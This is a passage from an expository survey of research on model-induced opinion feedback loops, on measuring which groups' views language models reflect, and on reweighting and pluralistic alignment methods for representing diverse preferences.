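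*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more gradual version, in which users' tastes move part of the way towards the model's average output in each round. Without fresh data, any response will take over if it starts with a large enough lead among users whose tastes already suit it. With enough fresh data, the system reaches the same result from every starting point.

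Their image experiments show this less clearly than the mathematics does. Simulated users who initially liked aeroplanes drove the model to more than 95 percent aeroplanes in 20 rounds, while users who initially liked cats drove it towards cats. But the two runs began with different tastes, not different shares of aeroplanes and cats. Tastes also moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so fixed tastes would have produced much the same outcome.

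The guarantee about fresh data is also very conservative. When a one-point difference in score gives odds of *e* to 1, the theorem requires more than 99 percent of the training data to be fresh. In the experiments, where the simulated users favored higher scores much more strongly, 90 percent was enough to keep the classes close to equal. The theorem shows that fresh data can remove path dependence, but it is a poor guide to how much a developer needs.

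People's beliefs may follow a model in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which people tell an AI system their beliefs, and the system combines them and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. If the system gives each of *n* people's beliefs a weight of *a*, and each person gives the system's report a weight of *b*, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer whenever *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above a tenth. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a report that combines many opinions, and that fact-checking also counteracts this feedback.

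### Evidence from real use

Qiu and colleagues also looked for such a loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. This finding, some of the only evidence from outside a laboratory or simulation, is consistent with people's ideas narrowing as models learn from them. But the range could also have fallen because the new versions attracted different users or were useful for different tasks. In some cases diversity increased, which the researchers suggest may reflect people learning to use the models in more ways.

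Individual steps of the loop have better support. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' later opinions on the topic, and others in which help from AI made people's creative work more alike. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B, a large web dataset for training image models, already contains AI-generated images. No study follows the same opinion from a model to its users, into the next model's training data and then into that model's output. None of the cited studies measures what share of newly collected text comes from models, although the table shows that this share makes a large difference.

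### Keeping other answers in the data

Developers can weaken the loop at several points. They can keep old human text and add new text, so that each model's output makes up only part of the next model's data. They can also choose fresh data to protect the kinds of content that are disappearing. In one test, Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four rare image classes at 8 percent or more of the output. When the fresh data contained equal amounts of every class, all four fell short, even with half of the training data fresh. A mixture designed to protect the rare classes succeeded with only a third of the training data fresh. That mixture cost slightly more because Wei and colleagues assumed rare images were expensive, and the developer had to decide in advance which classes to protect.

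Prompts can bring out less common answers too. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses they could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mainly gave less common ideas a larger share.

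Fresh human data may become harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts, hoping to compare their answers with the models'. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left them out of the analysis.

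## Whose views finished models reflect

Researchers can look for the combined effect of web text, votes and annotators by asking a finished model the questions pollsters ask the public. If its answers resemble one group's much more than another's, the first group may have influenced the model more, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove this.

### Measuring the match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues developed the usual method, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They gave a model each question and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who had chosen each answer, both in the public as a whole and in 60 demographic groups.

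The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. If a question has *N* possible answers, the score is

1 − *W*/(*N* − 1),

averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose everyone in a group trusts scientists "a great deal", the first of four answers. A model that always gives the second answer, "a fair amount", scores 2/3, while one that always gives the last, "not at all", scores 0.

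A model can agree with a group's most common answer and still score badly. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked one of Anthropic's models whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. If all the other Americans chose democracy, the model agreed with the majority, but by the formula above it scores only 1 − (0.412 − 0.0135), or 0.60, while a model that gave each answer a probability of 50 percent would score 0.91.

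About 83 percent of Russians chose the economy, so the same model scores 0.18 with them. No single set of answers can match both countries, since a model that matched Americans perfectly would score only 0.58 with Russians.

### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups had views closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model did. All the models poorly reflected the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

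OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The base model, davinci, scored 0.774 for how well it matched liberals' views and 0.773 for conservatives'. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, matched both groups less well, but its score fell less for liberals (to 0.721) than for conservatives (to 0.683).

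The main reason was that text-davinci-003's answers lacked variety. On most questions, it put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. It matched the most common answers of liberals and moderates well, but not the disagreement within either group. This fits RLHF's tendency to amplify majorities.

Durmus and colleagues extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. Anthropic's model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

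### Evenly spread answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) demonstrated a weakness in the method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models' responses were spread almost evenly across the options on every question, even where nearly all Americans give the same answer.

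Evenly spread answers match some populations better than others for reasons unrelated to training. On the democracy question, a coin toss would score 0.99 with people in Turkey, 0.91 with Americans and 0.67 with Russians, because Turkish opinion was almost equally divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in other surveys too, including opinion polls, models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

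This is a serious problem for claims about which group a base model resembles, especially because davinci's scores for different political groups ranged only from 0.768 to 0.792. It is less clear that the problem explains the results for feedback-trained models. Santurkar and colleagues had reordered the answers and reported that their findings held. The lack of variety also appears in tests without answer letters, described below.

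### What reward models favour

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the survey method to seven open reward models, which don't produce the refusals and invalid answers that chatbots give.

Elle had a reward model score every possible answer to each poll question, then used softmax to turn the scores into shares. The questions came from the American polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. A second test used the PRISM participants' data.

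The overall match depended mostly on the reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 with PRISM participants. But the groups that matched better or worse were largely the same across the seven models. In the American polls, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and also matched people on low incomes well. The worst matches were with some religious groups and people at either political extreme. The models' rankings were very similar for income (an average correlation of 0.91) but much less so for education (0.42), so the finding about education is less secure.

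These groups are nearly the opposite of the wealthy, educated liberals whom OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best. The reward models came from other developers, which may explain the difference. The reward models may also have given many answers similar scores, though Elle did not test this. Softmax would then spread the shares evenly across answers, which would match groups with divided opinions better than people at the political extremes, who probably agree with one another more.

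Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made almost no difference, and most models matched the group better without the instruction. Elle did not train language models with these reward models, and the language models' answers could be quite different after reinforcement learning.

### Countries and languages

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison between countries. It tested eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The models gave a percentage for each answer. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 with the United States and Chile, but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 did not match China especially well, and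 its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's.

A country can score well simply because its people hold typical opinions, so Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average of all countries' answers would match each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did, and it matched some other wealthy countries better. It matched most countries worse than the average did, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya. This was also true of Chile, despite its high score.

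Models usually matched a country's views more closely when questioned in the local language. Liu and colleagues tested eight languages in ten countries, and the match improved in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3's score for China rose from 0.80 to 0.85 when the questions were in Chinese, though GPT-5's score for Germany fell very slightly in German. Durmus and colleagues had found no improvement from asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They tested an older model, had it translate the questions itself, and measured probabilities instead of asking for percentages. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

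The language of a question also affects whom models credit for inventions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, collecting almost 76,000 answers. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85 percent of answers to questions asked in Russian, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who developed movable type in China, 19 points more often in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. Alexander Graham Bell, the Wright brothers and Isaac Newton appeared in at least 98 percent of answers in every language.

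Models presented one person's claim as settled in only 4.6 percent of answers. Asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by 80 percent, after adjusting for differences such as answer length. Guey and colleagues note that the cause may simply be which names appear together in each language's text. Russian accounts of the radio influence answers to Russian speakers much more than answers to everyone else, while the English-speaking world's best-known inventors appear in answers regardless of language.

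### How stable are the scores?

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) confirms that models cluster towards Western and self-expressive values. That fits Meta's five-country study, in which only 41 percent of people scored as high as even the lowest-scoring models. But small differences between models mean little, because random variation and changes in wording had a larger effect than the differences between models for 49 of 117 combinations of a model and a question. Some models refused to answer so many questions that the researchers could not place them.

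*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind such surveys: that a model's answers are stable, that a match on some issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model adopt a culture's perspective. All three failed in its tests. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion, which contradicts the second assumption.

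The way researchers ask a model for survey answers can affect how well it matches human opinion more than the group they ask it to represent. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared several methods on three surveys. The average match was about 64 percent when they asked models for one answer at a time and combined the results, and 80 percent when they asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. Adding a demographic description to the prompt raised these figures by about two points at most. A simple statistical correction, fitted to real survey answers, improved the match by 16.3 percent on average, though it made the match worse for some groups. Between one and ten examples could be enough for the correction. These results suggest that part of the mismatch comes from how models express a distribution.

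### What group averages leave out

Demographic groups are also a crude way to describe opinion. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 65 percent of one and 55 percent of the other support a policy. Someone who guesses that every person supports it will be right 60 percent of the time, and knowing each person's group won't improve the guesses. A model could match both groups' averages and still be a poor fit for many of their members.

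Models asked to represent a group can also turn a tendency into a stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, Anthropic's model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 percent. Only about 31 percent of Russians had chosen that answer, and 42 percent had called such sex acceptable.

A model can match a population's answers to every survey question and still get wrong which opinions people hold together. Suppose half the public supports higher taxes and half supports higher spending, and they are mostly the same people. A model could get both proportions right but pair the answers at random, creating many people who want one without the other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Versions of a model trained on Reddit posts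 from particular groups matched the answers to individual questions better than a model that was only told which group to represent. Telling the model which group to represent worked slightly better for reproducing which opinions go together, but neither approach came close to the real pattern.

### Giving opinions and predicting them

A model may be able to predict how people's opinions divide without showing the same variety in its own answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in three base models and the finished model built from each, using 59 economics questions from an American poll. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual participants in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the poll's categories. In the other, they predicted the percentage of people who would choose each answer.

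The table shows the average error, which is the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the public:

| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, finished | Predictions, base | Predictions, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The finished models did much worse in the interviews but slightly better at prediction in two of the three pairs. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size. Raising the temperature did not restore the missing variety.

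The base models' advantage comes partly from avoiding extremes. Spreading answers evenly would give an error of 27.1, about the same as theirs. The base models clearly outperformed an even spread on the Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, and they reproduced much of the pattern of which groups resemble each other.

These results suggest that models' views narrow mainly after pretraining, and that the narrowing affects what a model says more than what it can predict. The high scores in Liu and colleagues' study are therefore limited evidence of what models tell users, since GPT-5 may predict the spread of opinion in a country well and still give nearly every user from that country the same answer. The evidence on narrowing covers only one subject and fairly small models, and the base and finished models needed different prompts.

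### From a skew to its cause

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to separate the parts of training that follow pretraining. The researchers saved copies of Llama and Qwen models during training and asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning on example responses changed the models' positions quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, the collection of real conversations with GPT models, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 15 points.

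Preference training usually had less effect, because the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets tend to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues made the two responses differ clearly in values, preference training changed the model's positions. Even with standard data, two of the three preference training methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. The study measured which way the answers leaned and did not isolate the influence of pretraining, so it doesn't show at which stage of training variety disappears.

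Other comparisons rule out simple explanations but do not identify the cause. OpenAI's models best matched groups that resembled the InstructGPT annotators, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that different people may have annotated data for OpenAI's commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the company's base models, so human feedback does not always produce the same shift. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF made little difference to whose opinions Anthropic's model matched.

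That model's American lean has several possible sources. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of its annotators were North American. Anthropic had also trained it on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The principles may have had little effect, or they may have weakened the lean. Quality filters and the reward model's starting point could also contribute, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language models they start from. To isolate the annotators' influence, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same prompts and candidate responses, using labels from a different group of people for each copy, and then survey both.

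Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral answers about immigration probably came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides and wrote many of the responses in WildChat. If so, OpenAI's choices about how its chatbot should behave reached a Llama model through a public dataset. Someone who surveyed only the finished model might mistakenly attribute its neutrality to moderate annotators, although no annotator took part in that stage of its training.

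## Reweighting the data: methods, results and limits

A developer who finds that a model reflects some groups more than others can keep one shared target and change how much each item, person or group counts towards it. These weights can correct for how often people saw an answer, who judged it, or how badly the current model serves a group. In every case, the developer first has to decide what the weights should achieve.

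### What the weights should aim at

The right weights depend on the role annotators play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators can be an extension of the developer, applying its judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can be an authority, with a right to decide because they represent the wider population.

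A developer who wants annotators to extend its own judgement should hire people who agree with it, and weighting their responses to match the public would make the results worse. A developer who wants evidence should ask people with medical knowledge about the right dose of a medicine, but a representative sample about what a community finds offensive, where the share of people who object is part of the answer rather than noise. Giving annotators the authority to decide requires a random and representative group, and Coyne adds that the developer must probably also consent to follow the group's decisions.

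Problems arise when a developer mixes these roles. Suppose it hires only annotators who agree with its researchers, then weights their ratings so that each group's share matches the census. The weighting can't recover the views of the dissenters the developer screened out. If the developer also advertises the result as the public's choice, it can shift responsibility for bad outputs onto people who had little say.

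Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate questions. The developer could settle matters of style itself, ask experts about facts and ask the community about offensiveness. A representative group would decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election. That example is debatable because the question has a factual answer, so a vote could reasonably settle only whether the chatbot should give it. Collecting separate judgements also leaves open how much each should count when they conflict.

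### Correcting for exposure

Researchers who study recommender systems have developed a method that corrects for differences in what people had the chance to see. Suppose a site shows answer A 900 times and gets 450 likes, and shows answer B 100 times and gets 60 likes. A has more likes, but 60 percent of the people who saw B liked it, compared with 50 percent for A.

Inverse propensity scoring divides each like by the probability that the site showed the answer, called its propensity. A's 450 likes become 450/0.9, or 500, and B's 60 likes become 60/0.1, or 600. These are the expected numbers of likes if the site showed each answer 1,000 times.

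Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, explain why this works by comparing a recommendation to a treatment in a medical study. Let *y* be a person's reaction to an item and *p* the probability that the data include it. With probability *p*, the reaction adds *y*/*p* to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it therefore adds

*p* × *y*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *y*,

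however unevenly the site shows its items. The calculation fails if *p* is zero. When nobody can see an item, there is no reaction to multiply.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. A single reaction's contribution has variance *y*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 0.1*y*² for an item with a 90 percent chance of appearing and 99*y*² for one with a 1 percent chance. One like for the second item counts as 100 likes, so a few unusual users can change the result. Even in the example above, B's lead of ten percentage points has a standard error of about five, so it could be due to chance.

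Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on Yahoo's song ratings. People mostly rate songs they chose to hear, so those ratings give a distorted picture of their taste. Yahoo had also asked 5,400 users to rate ten songs picked at random, which provided a fair test. The predictions of the model trained with weights were off by 0.81 points on average, compared with 1.15 for the same kind of model without weights. In an experiment with an online coat shop, the improvement was much smaller, with the average error falling from 0.92 to 0.86. For the songs, the researchers needed a small part of the random ratings to estimate the propensities.

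A search engine can estimate propensities by changing the order of its results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, swapped the top result with one further down and compared how often people clicked the same result in each position. On a live search engine for scientific articles, people were about an eighth as likely to look at the lowest positions tested as at the top one, so a click there counted about eight times as much. A ranking trained on roughly 7,200 weighted clicks beat the engine's hand-tuned one.

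In simulations, however, weighting did worse than ignoring the bias when there was little data. Clipping, which caps the largest weights, helped because although it added some bias, it reduced noise. For the same reason, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating a small propensity was safer than underestimating it.

Dividing by exposure does not remove imitation. In the news-site experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a false up-vote attracted further up-votes without moving the comment up the page, so those extra votes would stay in the data after the correction. Joachims and colleagues note that their model could account for the extra trust people place in top results, but a developer would have to measure that trust first.

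The correction must also account for who saw each item. If the site showed B mainly to people it expected to like it, the 60 percent figure is too high. Using a separate propensity for each person and item can fix this, but only if everyone had some chance of seeing B.

The same method works for comparisons between a model's responses. Brodkey and colleagues divide each result by the probability that their algorithm chose that pair, so the algorithm can concentrate on responses the model is likely to give without biasing the estimates. With *m* candidate responses, their bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of *m*/2, or to a tenth with 20 candidates. But a response that is not among the candidates has no chance of being chosen, so a larger weight does not help a religious annotator who has only secular answers to choose from.

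### Sharing out exposure

A developer can also change what people see next, which affects the data before they need correcting. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates the problem with six applicants for a programming job. Between 78 and 80 percent of employers consider each of the three men suitable, and 75 to 77 percent consider each of the three women suitable. A site that ranks the applicants by these figures puts all the men first.

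A common estimate of the attention paid to position *j* is 1/log(1 + *j*). By this formula, the women get 45 percent less exposure than the men, although the share of employers they are suitable for is only 3 percentage points lower. (Singh and Joachims give 30 percent, which is close to the absolute gap of 0.32 when first place counts as 1.) They point out that this small difference in suitability could exist just because 3 percent of employers are prejudiced. In that case, the ranking would let the prejudice of a few employers greatly reduce the exposure of every woman on the list.

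One solution is to choose at random among several rankings. The site decides how much exposure each group should get, then calculates the probability of using each ranking that makes the results as useful as possible to employers within that limit.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, instead track the attention and relevance of each person or item over a long series of rankings, with the aim of giving everyone attention in proportion to their relevance. Someone who has received less than their share moves up in a later ranking, as long as that ranking's quality stays above a chosen minimum. If relevance is the share of viewers who like an answer, B would get 6/11 of the attention in the earlier example and A 5/11, whereas a fixed ranking would always put B first.

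*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) links cumulative advantage to how rankings distribute exposure. If a rule only requires better items to rank higher, a tiny lead can bring a large gain in exposure, so popular items can become more popular. Giving similar exposure to similarly relevant items prevents this. It also keeps propensities above zero, which inverse propensity scoring requires. Meta's limit on the share of training conversations from any one chat character is a cruder way of distributing exposure.

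Biega and colleagues use the system's own relevance scores to measure how much attention each item deserves. If those scores come from old clicks, dividing attention this way can preserve an early lead while appearing fair. The researchers suggest giving every item equal attention when the scores are suspect and nobody can correct them. That removes the early lead but gives bad answers as much exposure as good ones.

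### Correcting the annotator pool

Weights can also correct for an unrepresentative pool of judges. Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of the population but provides 100 of 1,000 labels. Each of its labels gets a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each of the other 900 gets a weight of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If influence is proportional to labels, this raises the group's effective weight (its share of influence divided by its share of the population) from one third to one.

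The cost is again precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/1,444, or about 692, so the correction reduces precision as much as discarding 308 labels would. If the group had provided only ten labels, each would have a weight of 30, the effective sample size would be about 105, and ten people would represent 30 percent of the population.

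These weights also assume that the people who took part resemble the rest of their group. Tripling the weight of religious online workers does not add the views of religious people who never do online work. If one annotator provided most of the group's labels, tripling the weight triples that person's influence.

Even perfect population weights do not give a minority a proportionate share of the output. Suppose everyone in the group prefers one response and everyone else prefers another. Under standard RLHF with *β* = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, applying the weights raises the group's response from about one in 3.5 billion outputs to one in 4,800, or 0.02 percent. The developer would have to count the group as 48 percent of the population to get its response into 30 percent of outputs, and counting it as 55 percent would raise that share to 88 percent.

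Population weights matter much more when the larger group is divided. Suppose 45 percent of the larger group and 90 percent of the smaller one prefer response B to response A. Without weights, B has 49.5 percent support and makes up 45 percent of the output. With weights, its support rises to 58.5 percent and its share of the output to 97 percent. The smaller group now decides the result, but response A makes up only 3 percent of the output even though 41.5 percent of the weighted population prefers it.

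Whether this is unfair depends on the annotators' role. If they are estimating how a community divides, the output loses most of the information they provided. If they are acting as an authority, majority rule is, as Coyne notes, the usual way to settle disagreements, and one that people accept more readily when they can expect to win on other questions. A group that loses on nearly every question can't expect that.

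### Protecting the worst-off group

Training one model for the whole population can leave some groups worse off than random choice would. In the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues, picking one of the four coffees at random gave the worst-off group a distortion (lower is better) of 1.12, compared with 1.25 and 1.28 for two methods that learned a single mix for everyone. Random choice was much worse in a second study, where two of the six answers were false. Still, the coffee result is one reason a developer might change what training maximises as well as who provides the labels.

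Two methods from 2024 concentrate on the group that is doing worst. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each group and improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, uses no reward models and gives more weight to groups whose preferences the language model fits badly.

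These methods can prevent a majority from taking nearly all the output. Suppose two groups want opposite answers and care equally. The worse-off group does best when the model gives each answer half the time. This holds whether the smaller group is 40 percent of the population or 1 percent, so a tiny group can have a very large effective weight. The rule, taken literally, would also make 99 percent of people much worse off to make the remaining 1 percent slightly better off.

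Comparing groups also requires knowing how well off each one is to begin with, which preference data do not show. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant makes high-income students one point worse off and low-income students twenty points better off. If both groups start at zero, a rule that protects the worse-off group leaves out the mention, because including it would put high-income students at −1. If low-income students start 30 points behind, the rule includes it. The students' comparisons would be the same in both cases.

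*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts the weights gradually instead of concentrating on one group. The method keeps a running average *h* of how well the model has matched each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the group's weight in proportion to *e*^((1 − *h*)/0.1). If one group's average is 0.7 and another's is 0.8, the first gets 73 percent of the weight and the second 27 percent. As the first group catches up, the weights become more equal. When scores are almost the same across groups, the method uses a plain average.

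The researchers tested APPA on survey questions with three small models. The largest improvement they report in matching the worst-off group, compared with averaging, was 28 percent, for one model that ranked answers to match opinion in different countries. The other two models improved by 17 and 22 percent on that task. For demographic groups within the United States, the gains on the ranking task were only 2 to 10 percent. Two of the three models had served the worst-off American group slightly better before this stage of training, and for two of them a rule that used only the lowest group's score did better than APPA.

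The scores came from a model that predicts each group's survey answers, not from people judging responses. The language models were also prompted to predict what a typical group would choose. Improving on this task may not change what a chatbot tells its users, since finished models can predict a range of opinion without expressing it.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who plans ahead can avoid some of the noise that weights add. In the earlier example, taking 300 of the 1,000 labels from the under-represented group would make weights unnecessary and keep the full sample.

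Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited budget when an AI model fills in the labels that people do not provide. The AI predicts each person's choices from a written profile, and it predicts some people much less accurately than others. The method estimates how much each new human label would improve the data, and gives it a value roughly proportional to

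*s* × *w* × (*U* + 0.5)^(*ρ* − 1).

Here *s* is the expected error the label would remove, *w* is the priority the developer assigns to the person, and *U* is the current accuracy of that person's labels, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 1, the last part has no effect. If *ρ* is −5, a label from someone with an accuracy of 0.77 is worth 58 percent more than an equally informative one from someone at 0.87.

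Priorities strongly affected the choice of labels. The researchers made a random tenth of the people a priority group. With *ρ* = 1, doubling the group's priority gave it more than a third of the budget and raised the accuracy of its labels by 9 to 10 percentage points. Average accuracy fell, as did accuracy for the people whose preferences the AI predicted worst. Setting *ρ* to −5 reduced both these losses and the priority group's gain.

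Most of that effect disappeared after training. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the priorities, the trained models' scores changed by at most 0.13 percentage points. A developer could therefore greatly increase a group's share of the human labels without noticeably changing how well the model predicts that group's preferences.

Choosing informative labels mattered more. With human labels for 20 percent of the comparisons, the method achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement from using true labels for all of them. That improvement was probably only a point or two on a 100-point scale, judging from the reported differences between methods. Thirteen people also ranked responses by how well they suited a described person. On average, they ranked the method's responses about level with the fully labelled model's, but they ranked the fully labelled model's first more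 often.

The preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, and the "human" labels came from existing data. The method also relies on three other language models to estimate where the first one is wrong. If all four make the same errors about a group, the method will underestimate the need to ask that group's members.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Bridging methods favour answers that people with different views approve of. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, is a well-known example. It estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and favours notes that raters with different viewpoints find helpful.

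Suppose 70 percent of annotators belong to one group and 30 percent to another, and they approve of three answers at these rates:

| Answer | Larger group | Smaller group | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| B | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 60% |
| C | 15% | 85% | 36% | 15% |

An average favours A, while a bridging score based on the lower of the two groups' approval rates favours B. Multiplying the two rates also favours B. If a developer used such a score as the reward, strong training would amplify the answer with the broadest support instead of the larger group's favourite.

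A bridging score can select a compromise only if the candidates include one. It can also penalise a true answer that one side dislikes, or favour a vague one that nobody objects to. It gives little help to a minority with an unusual need. For example, it would leave out the Pell Grant information, which most students would rather not read.

### Defining the groups

Most of these methods need a list of groups, and the choice can determine who benefits. A model may serve women and rural residents well on average but serve rural women badly. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, and most would have very little data. Brodkey and colleagues avoid learning each combination separately, but the developer still has to choose the groups. In their coffee study, they chose the groups by judgement after looking at a separate part of the data.

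Members of a demographic group often disagree, so giving older annotators more weight also increases the influence of those who agree with younger annotators. Grouping annotators by their past ratings can reflect their opinions more closely, but it may be hard to explain to users what such a group represents or to check whether it makes sense.

Weights give people a reason to misrepresent themselves. In the earlier example, a label from the under-represented group counts almost four times as much as any other, so an organised campaign would gain by claiming to belong to that group. With inverse propensity scoring, five false likes for an item with a 1 percent chance of appearing count as 500. Under a rule that protects the worst-off, a group can gain weight by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. Bridging is harder to exploit, since a campaign would also need accounts that convincingly behave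 like its opponents. Clipping limits the damage from any single label but also limits the correction for honest people who are rare in the data.

Checking whether people belong to a group means collecting information about their religion, income or politics, which many would prefer to keep private. Srewa and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping each group's preference data on its own computer. The central server sends responses to each group and receives only the group's scores for them. Someone still has to know who belongs to which group, and the scores can reveal what a small group thinks about a sensitive question.

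## Pluralistic alignment: replacing the single target

Reweighting can put the right people's preferences into the reward and still produce a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. Pluralistic alignment changes what the model does when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

- An **Overton** model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
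- A **steerable** model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

### One question, three kinds of answer

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares these forms using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its made-up figures, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access.

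Suppose also that people who want exemptions would rather have a broad expansion than no change, and that everyone else ranks exemptions second. Broad expansion and exemptions then each win half of the comparisons between them, and each beats current access by 80 to 20. Under standard RLHF with *β* = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the model would recommend those two about equally often, and would recommend keeping current access about once in two million answers.

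An Overton model would explain all three positions every time. A view held by a fifth of the public would appear without having to be the most popular, so this form removes the winner-take-all effect for every view the developer accepts as reasonable. The model can still favour one position by putting it first or describing it more persuasively. This form also needs long answers, so it doesn't suit a request for a single word or a decision.

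A steerable model would answer from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. Users who know what to ask for could then avoid the majority's answer. Everyone else still gets the default, so the low-income students in the Pell Grant example would gain nothing unless they mentioned their circumstances. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering towards a broad group can produce stereotypes, as happened when Anthropic's model answered as a Russian.

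A distributional model would recommend the three policies in 50, 30 and 20 percent of its answers. This removes the amplification that RLHF adds, but someone who asks only once gets one view and may never learn that others exist. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend this form for simulating a population, such as to test a survey.

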